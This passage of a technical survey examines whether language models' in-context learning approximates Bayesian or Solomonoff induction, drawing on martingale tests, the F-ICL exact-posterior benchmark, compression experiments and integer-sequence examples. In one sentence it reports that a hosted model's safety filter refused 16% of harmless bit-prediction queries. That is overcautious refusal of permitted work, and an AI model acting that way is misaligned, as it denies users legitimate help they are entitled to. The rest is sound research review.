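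They gave language models a series of observations, had them generate many continuations, and measured whether the average values or the correlations between positions changed over the course of the continuations. They compared the results with the range a reference Bayesian predictor produced under the same procedure. The models were Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5, and, in some experiments, GPT-4.

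| Data | Observations given | Observations generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the Bayesian range, except GPT-4 on two of three coins |
| Coin tosses | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Normally distributed numbers | 100 | 50 | Clear violations by every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Symptoms and diagnoses in words | 80 | 40 | Violations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

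In other settings, GPT-3.5 also deviated from the reference Bayesian on the normally distributed numbers. Another test measured how quickly the models' uncertainty about a coin's bias fell as they received more tosses. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 fell too slowly, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues expected some violations in long continuations, so they put more weight on short ones. If a model has a 1% chance of a serious slip at each step, the chance of at least one slip is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. The violations on normally distributed numbers occurred in continuations only half as long as the sequence of observations, so they are harder to attribute to accumulated slips.

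They conclude that the results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in these models is Bayesian. This conclusion is too broad, because the test applies only to a Bayesian who assumes exchangeable data. The earlier mixture of a fair coin and strict alternation is exactly Bayesian, yet it fails the martingale test badly. After 0101010101, it gives 0 a probability of 0.996 for the next bit and 0.004 for the one after. Solomonoff induction also includes alternating sources, so it lacks the martingale property too.

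A language model has presumably trained on many patterned strings of digits, so it may be reasonable for it to give patterns some weight. After 50 irregular tosses, most simple patterns should have very little weight left. Sources that change partway through are harder to rule out. A Bayesian who allowed for them would make different forecasts for near and distant tosses, and the difference could grow with distance. The violations are strong evidence that the models do not treat the data as exchangeable. This is a practical problem for anyone using them to fill in missing patients in a trial, but the models may still be averaging over a wider set of sources.

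GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also trained to follow instructions after pretraining. The meta-training theorem concerns only the pretraining loss, so the results for Llama 2, Mistral, and GPT-3 are more relevant. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer models may show larger or smaller violations.

### What would count against the claim

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* replies that the theory predicts Bayesian behavior only at the optimum of training. On this view, the violations show a gap between the ideal predictor and practical models of limited size but don't contradict the theory.

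The reply is logically correct, but it makes the context claim hard to refute. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on human text, so a defender can blame any deviation on the model not having reached it. Calling a model Bayesian without specifying a prior is also not very informative. Sterkenburg made a similar objection to approximations that leave the universal machine unspecified.

The claim can be tested by looking at trends. If pretraining pushes networks towards a Bayesian mixture, their deviations from it should shrink as their loss approaches the minimum. Researchers could run the martingale test on models that differ only in size and have had no training after pretraining. If the violations stayed the same or grew as the loss fell, that would count against the claim. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on coin tosses, but instruction training makes this comparison unreliable.

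Li and Teng's argument implies that violations on long lists of random numbers, which are probably rare in pretraining data, are weaker evidence against Bayesian inference than violations on common kinds of text would be.

There is already some evidence against a strict version of the claim in settings where the optimum is known. Raventós and colleagues found that, above the diversity threshold, training transformers on more sequences moved them away from the Bayesian mixture over their training tasks and towards a different Bayesian predictor that happened to be more useful. "Approximately Bayesian" can describe both outcomes, so it predicts little unless one specifies in advance which prior the network will learn.

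### Next-token loss and simplicity

A different theory tries to derive the prior's preference for simplicity from the training objective. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, start from prequential coding, a method of compressing data while learning from them. A learning algorithm T fits a model to the first i observations, uses this model to encode the next one, and then repeats the process with i + 1 observations. The total length is

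L(D; T) = Σᵢ −log₂ p(dᵢ₊₁ | model that T fits to d₁, …, dᵢ)

In a network that learns in context, the parameters act as the learning algorithm T, and the internal state after reading the first i observations acts as the fitted model. The total next-token loss over a context is therefore exactly the prequential code length.

This length includes the extra loss from learning a complicated model, because predictions are poor until there are enough data to fit it. For 70 heads and 30 tails, Laplace's rule has a total loss of 91.3 bits. A predictor that assigned heads a probability of 0.7 from the start would have a loss of 88.1 bits, so learning this one number added 3.1 bits. A predictor that learned a separate bias for each of the 32 possible outcomes of the previous five tosses would have to learn 32 numbers, with no benefit if the sequence came from a single coin. Training on next-token loss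 favors learners that avoid this extra loss, while training only to reproduce data already in the context does not.

To obtain a bound on Kolmogorov complexity, one also has to count the learner itself:

K(D) ≤ L(D; T) + K(T)

up to a small constant. Without K(T), a learner could store the dataset in its own parameters and appear to compress it to almost nothing. Elmoznino and colleagues address this by training on many datasets, so that memorizing one of them helps little with the others. For a large language model, though, K(T) could be enormous compared with the length of any single context.

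The bigger problem for the link to Solomonoff induction is that in-context learning need not favor short programs. By the meta-training theorem, the learner with the lowest average code length is the Bayesian mixture over the training tasks, which favors tasks that were common in training, whether or not they have short programs. If most training tasks were complicated polynomials and only a few were straight lines, the best learner would initially favor the complicated polynomials. Next-token training produces a preference for short programs only if tasks with short programs are more common in the training data, or if the network's own biases favor them.

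The researchers compared ordinary in-context learners with a control of the same architecture that was trained to predict points already in its context. They used linear functions, sums of sine waves, and a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind. The ordinary learners predicted new points better after short contexts, but the difference disappeared after long ones. When fitting 15 points from noisy curves, the control used unnecessary high powers of x, while the ordinary learner's curves were simpler and closer to the truth. These results support the theory's main prediction, although nobody uses the control's objective in practice.

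After short contexts, the ordinary learners also did better than small networks trained from scratch on the same points by gradient descent. This is weaker evidence of a preference for simple models, because the in-context learners had already trained on many similar tasks, which would help them even without such a preference.

With enough data, the networks trained from scratch caught up, and on Mastermind they did better. The in-context learners were underfitting, meaning their models were too simple for the data. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest that one pass through a fixed number of layers allows too little computation, whereas gradient descent can run for as long as needed. The architecture also mattered. Only a standard transformer did well on Mastermind, but state-space models, which are recurrent, beat it on data from hidden Markov models.

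The preference for good compression failed most clearly in GPT-4. The researchers gave it a description of their Mastermind task and examples, but its loss was far higher than that of a small transformer trained on the task. It was also higher than the loss of a baseline that ignored the guesses and predicted each answer from its frequency in the context. If a Bayesian mixture gave this baseline a prior weight of w, its total loss would be at most log₂(1/w) bits higher than the baseline's. Either GPT-4 gave the baseline very little weight, or it was not predicting like a Bayesian mixture on this task.

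## Language models scored against exactly computed program mixtures

Researchers can calculate a mixture over short programs, or at least sample from one, whereas nobody can calculate the ideal predictor of human text. They can give a language model the output of those programs and compare its predictions with the mixture's. A close match would be good evidence for the context claim, because the model learned from text and not from random programs. A mismatch is harder to interpret, since a model could weigh evidence correctly and still start from a different prior.

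### GPT-2 on the output of random programs

In June 2025, a theoretical computer scientist spent a week running a test of this kind on GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. The test used 10,000 sequences of zeros and ones from the program sampler of Grau-Moya and colleagues, given to GPT-2 with commas between the bits. The researcher kept only GPT-2's probabilities for 0 and 1 and rescaled them to sum to 1, so any probability it assigned to other tokens did not hurt its score.

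Every GPT-2 model had a much lower total loss than Markov predictors based on context tree weighting, which had learned from another 10,000 outputs. A transformer trained directly on program output did best, but not by much. Larger GPT-2 models did not consistently beat smaller ones, although they seemed slightly better on long sequences.

The comparison transformer trained for only 52,000 steps, about a tenth of the 500,000 that Grau-Moya and colleagues used. Its loss had almost stopped falling, so longer training might not have changed the result much. A bigger limitation is that the vast majority of the outputs were short, so the total loss is weak evidence about how GPT-2 handles complex patterns.

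One commenter suggested that the test mainly shows that GPT-2 has an expressive internal language for patterns. In any sufficiently flexible language of this kind, simple hypotheses occupy exponentially more of the space than complicated ones, so even a model that guessed hypotheses at random until one fitted the data would make predictions somewhat like those of the universal prior. The researcher left open whether GPT-2 approximates Solomonoff induction or does something else that happens to work on these sequences. A low loss cannot distinguish between these possibilities, but comparing a model's probabilities with an exact posterior might.

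### An exact posterior over short programs

Ozelim and Zenil (2026) made such a comparison in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, using a benchmark called F-ICL. They ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions, rather than a sample, on a very small machine called F. F resembles BrainPhoque but has only five instructions: `<` and `>` move along the tape, `[` and `]` form loops, and `+` flips the bit in the current cell. The input is on the tape at the start.

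When a program ends, its output is the row of bits in all the cells it visited. Runs that exceed 1,024 steps count as never ending.

A program with L instructions has a description length of (L + 1) log₂ 6 bits, rounded up, because the instructions and the end marker are each one of six symbols. Its prior weight is 2 to the power of minus that length. The posterior prediction is the weighted average of the predictions of all programs that don't contradict any example.

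With at most two instructions, there are 13 valid programs, few enough to check by hand. Suppose the only example is that input 11 gives output 01. Three programs fit:

| Program | Output | On input 11 | On input 00 | On input 10 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `<` | A blank cell (0), then the first input bit | 01 | 00 | 01 | 2⁻⁶ |
| `<>` | The same | 01 | 00 | 01 | 2⁻⁸ |
| `+>` | The first input bit flipped, then the second | 01 | 10 | 00 | 2⁻⁸ |

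The weights are in the ratio 4 to 1 to 1. For the new input 00, the posterior gives the output 00 a probability of 5/6 and the output 10 a probability of 1/6. If a second example shows that input 10 gives output 00, only `+>` remains, and the probability of the output 10 rises to 1.

Unused cells contain 0, so F's programs tend to print zeros, and the first output bit is a 1 only 27.8% of the time. To remove this bias in the full benchmark, Ozelim and Zenil gave each program an extra bit that determines whether to flip all the input and output bits. They also included a bit-flipped copy of every task. For some tasks, they gave less weight to programs that run longer.

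The models were scored on 120 induction tasks and 300 continuation tasks. In an induction task, the model receives up to eight input-output examples from a hidden program and predicts the output for another input. In a continuation task, the model receives one input and the beginning of the output, and gives the probabilities that the next symbol is 0, 1, or the end of the output. The outputs in the continuation tasks were three to eight bits long.

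### The keystroke reference

Ozelim and Zenil use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare a model's probabilities with the exact posterior. This is the average of the KL divergences from the two distributions to the distribution halfway between them. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and at most 1 bit.

In the example above, the posterior for input 00 gives output 00 a probability of 5/6 and the other output 1/6. A model that gives output 00 a probability of 1 has a divergence of 0.089 bits from this posterior, and a model that gives each output a probability of 1/2 has a divergence of 0.093 bits. The first model always gives the more probable output, but its probabilities are nearly as far from the posterior as the second model's. A model can therefore answer many questions correctly and still score badly on F-ICL.

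To put the divergences on a readable scale, the researchers defined the keystroke reference, a predictor that types 0, 1, or the end symbol at random with equal probability. It gives a string of n bits a probability of (1/3)ⁿ⁺¹. Write D for a model's average divergence from the posterior, D_K for the keystroke reference's, and D_W for that of the worst possible predictor. The score is

1 − D / (2 D_K), if D is at most D_K

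(D_W − D) / (2 (D_W − D_K)), otherwise

The exact posterior scores 1, the keystroke reference 0.5, and the worst predictor 0. The final score averages the two kinds of task.

A score below 0.5 means only that the model's probabilities are farther from the exact posterior than the keystroke reference's are. Ozelim and Zenil warn against concluding that the model does worse than making no inference at all, because the keystroke reference is itself a mixture over programs, for a machine that can print symbols but has no loops. The reference also favors short strings, as the exact posterior does.

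### Correct answers and poor probabilities

The researchers tested 105 serving configurations, counting the same model separately when it ran at a different numerical precision or through a different provider. The open models had 0.8 billion to 675 billion parameters, and the proprietary ones included several generations of GPT up to GPT-5.6. After eight examples, the best configurations answered 92% of the induction queries correctly, and the average was 62%. The posterior's most probable answer was correct 98% of the time after four examples and always correct after five.

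Only 81 configurations, of 46 different models, provided the probabilities needed for the score. Of the 46 models, 45 scored below the keystroke reference. The exception was gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored 0.51 at full precision. A few scores give an idea of the scale:

| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1.00 |
| Average posterior at each stage, ignoring the task | 0.73 |
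| Overall frequencies of outputs | 0.60 |
| Keystroke reference | 0.50 |
| Counting which bit follows which | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.43 |
| Counting zeros and ones | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.33 |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered 86% of the queries correctly despite its low score, and accuracy and score were not significantly correlated across models. The second and third predictors in the table do no inference about the task, but the researchers built them from the exact posteriors. No predictor without access to those posteriors is known to score well on the benchmark. Testing a network trained on the output of F's programs would be a valuable check, because such a network should score well if the benchmark measures what it is meant to.

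The errors suggest that the models often relied on surface patterns. Of the wrong answers, 46% had the wrong length, and 41% were exact copies of an output from the examples. After eight examples, copies made up 70% of the errors. In 69 of the 81 configurations, the models' probabilities were farther from the posterior after one example than after none.

When Ozelim and Zenil counted only induction predictions made after at least seven examples, the average score was 0.489, up from 0.414 over all stages. The number of configurations above the keystroke reference rose from 1 to 25, most of them recent models. But these later scores are based on few predictions, because by the final example 93% of tasks had only one candidate answer left and so could not distinguish between predictors.

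Model size had little apparent effect on closeness to the posterior. Among 32 models with known sizes, larger ones tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.39), but the correlation between size and the closeness score was only 0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.43). The interval rules out a large benefit from size but not a moderate one.

Post-training seemed to lower the scores. With instruction training, the score fell from 0.47 to 0.39 in one family of models and from 0.45 to 0.31 in another. This might be expected if pretraining moves a model towards Bayesian prediction, because later training has different objectives. However, these comparisons depend mostly on how models predict the end of an output.

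### Solved tasks that models later get wrong

The models often changed a correct answer to a wrong one after receiving another example. Across 98 configurations with complete results, this happened 6,545 times, while wrong answers became correct 13,702 times. Of the tasks that a configuration solved at some point, 24% ended with a wrong answer.

A Bayesian can also switch from a correct answer to a wrong one, even when the examples contain no errors. Suppose the true program has a prior weight of 0.2 and two wrong programs have weights of 0.5 and 0.3. The true program and the first wrong one predict A for the query, and the second wrong one predicts B, so A starts with a probability of 0.7. If the next example rules out only the first wrong program, the probability of A falls to 0.4, although the true program has become more probable. The Bayesian would then answer B until another example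 ruled out the second wrong program.

The exact posterior's top answer had 46 such losses against 406 gains, about one for every nine. All of the losses occurred at the first or second example, and the answer was correct again by the end. This pattern is much more orderly than the models', but the comparison is imperfect because the posterior's figures come from 480 tasks with longer hidden programs, whereas the models attempted only 120. Some changes in hosted models' answers may also be random. When Ozelim and Zenil sent identical prompts to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a second time, it gave the same answer only 86% of the time.

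The results on the flipped tasks are further evidence that the models don't always learn general rules. If a model learned the rule behind a task, flipping every bit in the examples and the query should flip its answer. The median model's answer flipped only 52% of the time. A model trained on human text might reasonably treat 0 and 1 differently at first, but after several examples this should rarely change its answer.

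### Whether the posterior is a fair standard

The most serious objection is that the prompt did not fully describe the program mixture the models were scored against. It mentioned a fixed hidden program but not the machine, the weighting of programs, or the limits on length and running time. A model could update perfectly but start from a very different prior over programs, and it would then score badly. Ozelim and Zenil accept this objection and propose repeating the test with a full description of the machine and prior, and again with an explanation of how they selected the tasks.

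The selection of tasks made the exact posterior a poor predictor of the benchmark's data. The researchers chose equal numbers of continuation tasks for each output length and each of three complexity levels, so outputs that F rarely produces were more common than the prior implies. The posterior's average loss on these outputs was 2.65 bits per symbol, while the keystroke reference's was 1.59. About half of the configurations (39 of 80) predicted the outputs better than the posterior did, so a model could lose points for making better predictions.

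The models' average loss was 1.86 bits per symbol higher than the keystroke reference's, so they still did much worse than random guessing among three symbols, a baseline that involves no posterior. Models trained on text thus made confident predictions about these outputs that were often wrong.

Errors in predicting when an output would end accounted for 89% of the divergence in the continuation tasks. No output in the benchmark is empty, yet the median model gave a probability of 0.44 to the output ending before its first bit. The prompt asked for a full stop to mark the end, and the researchers suspect that patterns the models learned from chat formats interfered. In a trial with five models, replacing the full stop with the letter x changed the divergence of four of them, by as much as 0.24 bits.

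Ozelim and Zenil therefore also compared only the probabilities of 0 and 1. On this measure, 69 of 80 configurations were still farther from the posterior than the keystroke reference, with an average divergence of 0.121 bits against 0.057. The main result holds, but the effect is much smaller. The ranking of the models changed almost completely, so the findings about size and later training may not hold for the bits themselves.

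Reading probabilities from individual tokens can also miss part of a model's prediction, because some tokenizers merge several digits into one token. A model may put probability on "01", for example, that the test does not credit to 0. Ozelim and Zenil checked this by crediting each token's probability to its first character, and the average divergence changed by no more than 0.005 bits in the four models they report. Formatting errors were more harmful. When the software failed to read a model's probabilities, it recorded equal values for all three symbols, which improved most models' scores. Ozelim and Zenil found and corrected several such cases.

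The probabilities also come from models working with little or no intermediate reasoning, because providers generally expose them only in that mode. A model that writes out a chain of thought could test possible rules before answering, so the results do not show the limits of what it can infer. The score cannot include models whose providers do not expose probabilities at all, such as Claude Fable 5. Its safety filter refused 16% of the induction queries, but when given all eight examples, the model answered 99% of the remaining queries correctly.

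### Bounds that hold for other priors

To answer the objection that another prior could be equally rational, Ozelim and Zenil use two versions of the regret bound for Bayesian mixtures. If a model is a mixture that gives the whole F-based predictor a weight of w, its total loss on any output exceeds that predictor's by at most log₂(1/w) bits. If the mixture gives a weight of w to the program that produced the output, its total loss on that output is at most log₂(1/w) bits, because the program predicts every symbol with certainty.

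Neither calculation requires knowing the model's prior. If the excess loss in the first case is 10 bits, w cannot be more than about 1 in 1,000, and if it is 20 bits, w cannot be more than about 1 in a million. The researchers applied both bounds to 23,998 pairs of a model configuration and an output:

| Quantity | Above 10 bits | Above 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Loss beyond that of the F-based predictor | 29.6% | 18.6% |
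| Total loss on the output | 86.7% | 39.3% |

The percentages for total loss are weaker evidence against the models than they appear. Guessing uniformly among the three symbols loses more than 10 bits on any output six or more bits long. The exact posterior loses about 17 bits per output, at 2.65 bits per symbol and an average of 6.5 symbols, including the end symbol. A Bayesian with a reasonable prior would often lose more than 10 bits on this benchmark, because the tasks include many outputs that are improbable under a simple prior.

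The excess loss relative to the F-based predictor is more informative, but a weight below 1 in a million is not necessarily irrational either. A 13-instruction program on F has a description length of 37 bits. Translating between F and another universal machine could easily take a program of similar length, so using short outputs does little to reduce the effect of the choice of machine. Ozelim and Zenil state this limitation.

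A better test is whether the loss keeps growing. By the second bound, a Bayesian's loss per symbol must eventually approach zero. At positions 5 to 8, the loss still averaged 2.3 bits per step, with outputs that had already ended counted as zero, but most of this came from the end symbol. The loss on the output bits alone was 0.59 bits per step and declined as the bound requires. Since every output ended by the ninth position, the test cannot rule out a Bayesian that needs longer to learn.

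The induction tasks have no such bound, because the model never sees the correct answer to the query. Ozelim and Zenil propose a version in which the model predicts each example's output before seeing it. This would also produce a longer sequence of predictions per task, which matters most for the argument.

### Comparison with a counting code

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, used a simpler reference. They report measurements from a companion study of 26 model checkpoints (saved versions of trained models) with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. The models predicted the next digit in sequences generated by a class of 177,591 programs. The paper also argues on theoretical grounds that next-token training does not by itself produce Solomonoff induction.

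The reference is the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, which extends the counting rule for coins with biases from Beta(½, ½) to larger alphabets. If a symbol has occurred c times among n symbols, and the alphabet has m symbols, the code gives it a probability of

(c + ½) / (n + m/2)

The code ignores order, so its total loss on any sequence of twelve zeros and twelve ones is 26.6 bits, whether the sequence alternates perfectly or looks random. A predictor that searches for short programs should do far better on the alternating sequence and only slightly worse on the random-looking one.

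By the regret bound for mixtures, a mixture that gives the code a weight of 0.10 can trail it by at most log₂(1/0.10), or 3.32 bits, on any sequence. On the sequences of twelve zeros and twelve ones, the mixture's total loss is therefore at most 30 bits, however badly its other hypotheses predict them. A larger shortfall means that a model cannot be a mixture with this much weight on the code. After 24 symbols, none of the 26 checkpoints stayed within the bound:

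| Checkpoint | Shortfall relative to the code | Largest weight the code could have |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 4.5 bits | 4.4% |
| Median | 36.5 bits | About 1 in 100 billion |
| Worst | 128 bits | About 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ |

The median result is poor for a practical predictor, because counting digits would have done much better. It is weaker evidence against universal induction, because the researchers chose the weight of 0.10, whereas Solomonoff induction would weight the code by the length of its program. On a machine as minimal as F, a program that counts symbols and calculates these fractions would probably need far more than 13 instructions, so its weight could be well below 2⁻³⁷. The test rules out only mixtures that give a simple counting rule substantial weight.

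Longer sequences provide a stronger test, because the allowed shortfall does not grow with length. Over 256 symbols, the shortfalls of the three best checkpoints leveled off at 7 to 13 bits. A mixture would behave this way if it gave the code a weight between about 1 in 100 and 1 in 8,000. The shortfalls of other checkpoints kept growing, which could not happen indefinitely with a mixture containing the code.

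The checkpoints also gave some probability to continuations that none of the 177,591 programs produces. A mixture over only those programs would never do this, though a mixture over a wider class would. Zenil and colleagues found that their measure of closeness to Solomonoff's weighting varied with how much probability the models put on tokens outside the alphabet, so the apparent effects of size or later training are hard to separate from a model's familiarity with the format. They conclude that neither size nor later training has been shown to move models towards a mixture weighted by program length.

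These results seem to conflict with the GPT-2 test, where much older models easily beat statistical predictors. However, the sequences came from different classes of programs, and the GPT-2 test used only the probabilities of the tokens 0 and 1, rescaled to sum to 1. Testing the same models on both sets of sequences, with and without this rescaling, would show how much of the difference comes from the treatment of other tokens.

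### The researchers' own methods

Zenil and Ozelim co-wrote both papers, and they work on rival methods. The Coding Theorem Method runs large numbers of small programs and estimates a string's complexity from how often they print it. The Block Decomposition Method combines such estimates for longer data. Zenil and colleagues recommend these methods as a route to better approximations of Solomonoff induction, so replication by a group without a stake in them would add a lot to the evidence. Ozelim and Zenil cite another benchmark, SuperARC, as independent support for their finding that newer models do not score better, but they also co-wrote that work. They say they will release F-ICL's data and code, which would let others repeat the tests with different prompts and machines.

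Zenil and colleagues also compared explicit program search with a small transformer. They generated sequences from 48 simple rules, gave each predictor the first 16 bits, and scored its predictions of the next 64. The transformer, trained only on those 16 bits, was right 54% of the time. A mixture that weighted the candidate rules by program length reached 65%, and priors based on the researchers' own complexity measures reached 64% and 72%. A mixture that gave equal weight to every rule consistent with the first 16 bits did best, at 75%.

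The program-based methods had a large advantage because their list of candidates included the correct rule. The transformer had no such list and no earlier training, so its result is not informative about large language models. Because equal weights succeeded, the experiment is much stronger evidence for having suitable hypotheses available than for favoring short programs.

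## Language models continuing number and symbol sequences

Researchers have also tested text-trained models on data that did not come from random programs, such as sales figures, photographs, recordings, and sequences from number theory. Nobody can calculate the ideal prediction for such data, so researchers usually compare the models with standard software or with the true continuation.

The tests measure three abilities: giving good probabilities for the next symbol, naming the rule behind a sequence, and writing a program that reproduces it. A model may have one of these abilities without the others. Solomonoff induction requires only good probabilities, because it predicts with a mixture of programs rather than a single one. A correct rule or program is still evidence that a model has found a pattern, unless the model memorized the sequence from its training text.

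### Numbers written as text

In early experiments, Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, gave models prompts made of numbers or arbitrary tokens. Some prompts contained input-output pairs, and others contained successive values of a function, such as a sine wave, for the model to continue. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) suggests that training on text might help with such tasks because written language often contains several items in a row that follow the same pattern. A model that can continue patterns in general will therefore predict text better. This explanation does not require a preference for short programs.

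Gruver and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, applied the idea to measurements over time and found that the results depended on how they wrote the numbers. *An Evaluation of Standard Statistical Models and LLMs on Time Series Forecasting* (2024) gives the example of 42235630, which GPT-3's tokenizer splits into 422, 35, and 630. The pieces do not correspond to fixed decimal places, which makes arithmetic patterns harder to detect. Gruver and colleagues therefore put commas between time steps and spaces between digits, so that each digit became one token. They also rescaled the data and kept a fixed number of decimal places, so they could drop the decimal point. *Time Series Forecasting with LLMs* (2024) illustrates this with the series 0.123, 1.23, 12.3, 123.0, which becomes "1 2, 1 2 3, 1 2 3 0, 1 2 3 0 0" with two decimal places.

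On a dataset about Australian wine, adding spaces between digits led to good forecasts from GPT-3 but worsened LLaMA-2's. LLaMA-2's tokenizer already separates digits, so the spaces only made the text less familiar. A poor forecast can therefore result from the format, as in the tests against exact posteriors.

The probability a language model gives a multi-digit number is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the comma that ends it. Suppose a model gives the digits 1, 6, and 7 and the comma probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, and 0.9 in turn. The number 167 then has a probability of 0.081 and a log loss of 3.6 bits. The comma has to count because without it the digits could be the start of 1670. Scoring every possible number this way gives a full distribution over the next value. Many time series follow a trend or a seasonal cycle, so a model can forecast them fairly well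 without finding an exact rule.

### Compressing images and speech

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) reported a more surprising result in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. They cut a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, grayscale image patches, recorded English speech, and random data into chunks of 2,048 bytes. A model predicted each chunk from left to right, with no memory of earlier chunks, and arithmetic coding used its probabilities to compress the chunk. The largest model, DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B, had 70 billion parameters and had trained on websites, books, and code. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of original size. The standard compressors worked on whole files instead of chunks.

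| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LZMA2 (general purpose) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 100.0 |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 100.0 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 107.8 |
| Small transformer trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |
| Chinchilla 1B | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 108.8 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |

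The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla 70B than the table does, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. The later review *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, which shares several authors with the paper, uses the table's figures.

Chinchilla's predictions improved as it processed more of each chunk, so at least part of the compression came from in-context learning. Memorization is an unlikely explanation, though Delétang and colleagues could not fully rule out that some websites contained images or audio encoded as text. The small transformer, with 3.2 million parameters and also trained on text, made images and speech more than twice as large, so training on text is not enough by itself to compress them. Chinchilla had both more parameters and more varied training data, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

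The last column is relevant to the regret bound for mixtures. On random data, Chinchilla 70B lost about 131 bits per chunk more than uniform guessing, while the small transformer lost about 20,000 more. A Bayesian mixture with losses like Chinchilla's could give uniform guessing a prior weight of up to about 2⁻¹³¹. That weight is small, but a mixture with the small transformer's losses would have to give uniform guessing practically no weight at all.

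These figures exclude the size of the model, although decompressing the files requires it. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla 70B takes up 140 gigabytes. Including it raises the figure for speech from 21% to 14,021%. Compared with FLAC, Chinchilla saves about a tenth of the original file size, so it would need to compress roughly 1.5 terabytes of speech before the saving exceeded the size of the model.

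Whether to count the parameters depends on the claim. The raw figures are appropriate for the context claim, which is about how well a finished model predicts new data, because Chinchilla's parameters were fixed before it received any of these chunks. The same figures would be misleading as evidence that the model is a short description of images or speech. In later work described in the review, some of the same researchers beat standard compressors with networks of up to 20 million parameters, even counting the parameters, but only on kinds of data that the networks had trained on.

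### A retest with more audio

The audio result has held up less well. In *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, Long, Novack and Donahue (2026) point out that the earlier work used only 8-bit audio, much lower in quality than CD audio. They tested Llama-2-7B on music, speech, birdsong, and sound effects at each dataset's original quality, and also trained transformers directly on the audio. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of original size for some of their datasets.

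| Dataset | FLAC | Llama-2-7B, trained on text | Transformer trained on audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits, 8-bit | 105 | 56 | 48 |
| Beethoven sonatas, 8-bit | 59 | 75 | 13 |
| LibriSpeech, 16-bit | 57 | 61 | 47 |
| Commercial music, 16-bit | 57 | 79 | 54 |
| Commercial music, 24-bit | 61 | 93 | 68 |

The text-trained model lost to FLAC on 11 of 12 datasets. It won only on short recordings of spoken digits, which FLAC made slightly larger. When Long and colleagues reduced the other recordings to 8 bits, the model beat FLAC on only one more dataset, a library of sound effects. It lost again on LibriSpeech, even though Delétang and colleagues had reported a clear win for the same Llama model on speech from that dataset. The two studies prepared their samples differently. For instance, Long and colleagues gave the model 1,024 audio samples at a time, whereas FLAC typically works in blocks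 of about 4,096.

The transformers trained on audio show how much structure the text-trained model missed, but they had already learned patterns typical of piano music or speech. FLAC is a better comparison because it isn't trained on audio. It predicts each sample from a weighted sum of earlier samples and stores the errors.

The retest weakens the case that training on text produces a general-purpose compressor, though losing to FLAC on short chunks does not by itself contradict the context claim. A mixture over programs can trail FLAC by up to the length of FLAC's program, and even a few kilobytes would exceed the length of a chunk. But predicting the next sample from the last few is much simpler than the complete codec, and a good universal predictor should learn to do it fairly quickly.

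### A sequence with two rules

The rule behind an integer sequence is often known, which makes it easier to check whether a model has found it. But a few terms rarely determine the rule. For example, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 could be followed by 32, if each term is double the last, or by 31, if the nth term is the largest number of regions one can make in a circle by joining n points on its edge with straight lines.

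Ganeshan (2026), in *Where Induction Runs Out*, provides a code that can measure the length of both rules. It covers recurrences, which calculate each term from earlier ones. Writing down a whole number k takes 2⌊log₂(k + 1)⌋ + 1 bits, plus one bit if it needs a sign. A recurrence requires two numbers for its general form (how many earlier terms it uses, and the degree of its coefficients), then the coefficients, then enough starting terms to run it. The Fibonacci rule takes 22 bits. The same code gives these lengths for the two rules here:

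| | Doubling | Regions of a circle |
|---|---|---|
| Next term | Twice the last term | 5a − 10b + 10c − 5d + e, where a is the last term, b the one before it, and so on |
| General form | 4 bits | 6 bits |
| Coefficients | 8 bits | 36 bits |
| Starting terms | 4 bits | 32 bits |
| Total | 16 bits | 74 bits |

A prior based on this code gives doubling a weight of 2⁻¹⁶ and the circle rule a weight of 2⁻⁷⁴. Both rules predict the first five terms with certainty, so the odds stay at 2⁵⁸ to 1 (about 3 × 10¹⁷ to 1) in favor of doubling. If the next term were 31, a mixture of just these two rules would incur a log loss of 58 bits on that term.

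The odds depend heavily on the language used to write the rules. The circle sequence also results from taking running totals of a row of ones four times, starting from 1 each time. In a language with a short command for running totals, the circle rule would be much shorter and the odds much less extreme.

People often use the circle sequence to warn against guessing a rule from a few examples, so it appears in human writing far more often than its length in this code would suggest. A model trained on text might reasonably give 31 a probability of one in a thousand. If 31 came next, the model's loss would be 10 bits rather than 58. But it would still answer 32 if asked for the most likely continuation, as would a predictor that weighed the two rules by length, so a test that scores only answers can't distinguish the two predictors.

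### Integer sequences and recall

The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) is a public collection of several hundred thousand sequences, many with formulas and commentary. It is a convenient source of test questions, but language models have probably trained on much of it.

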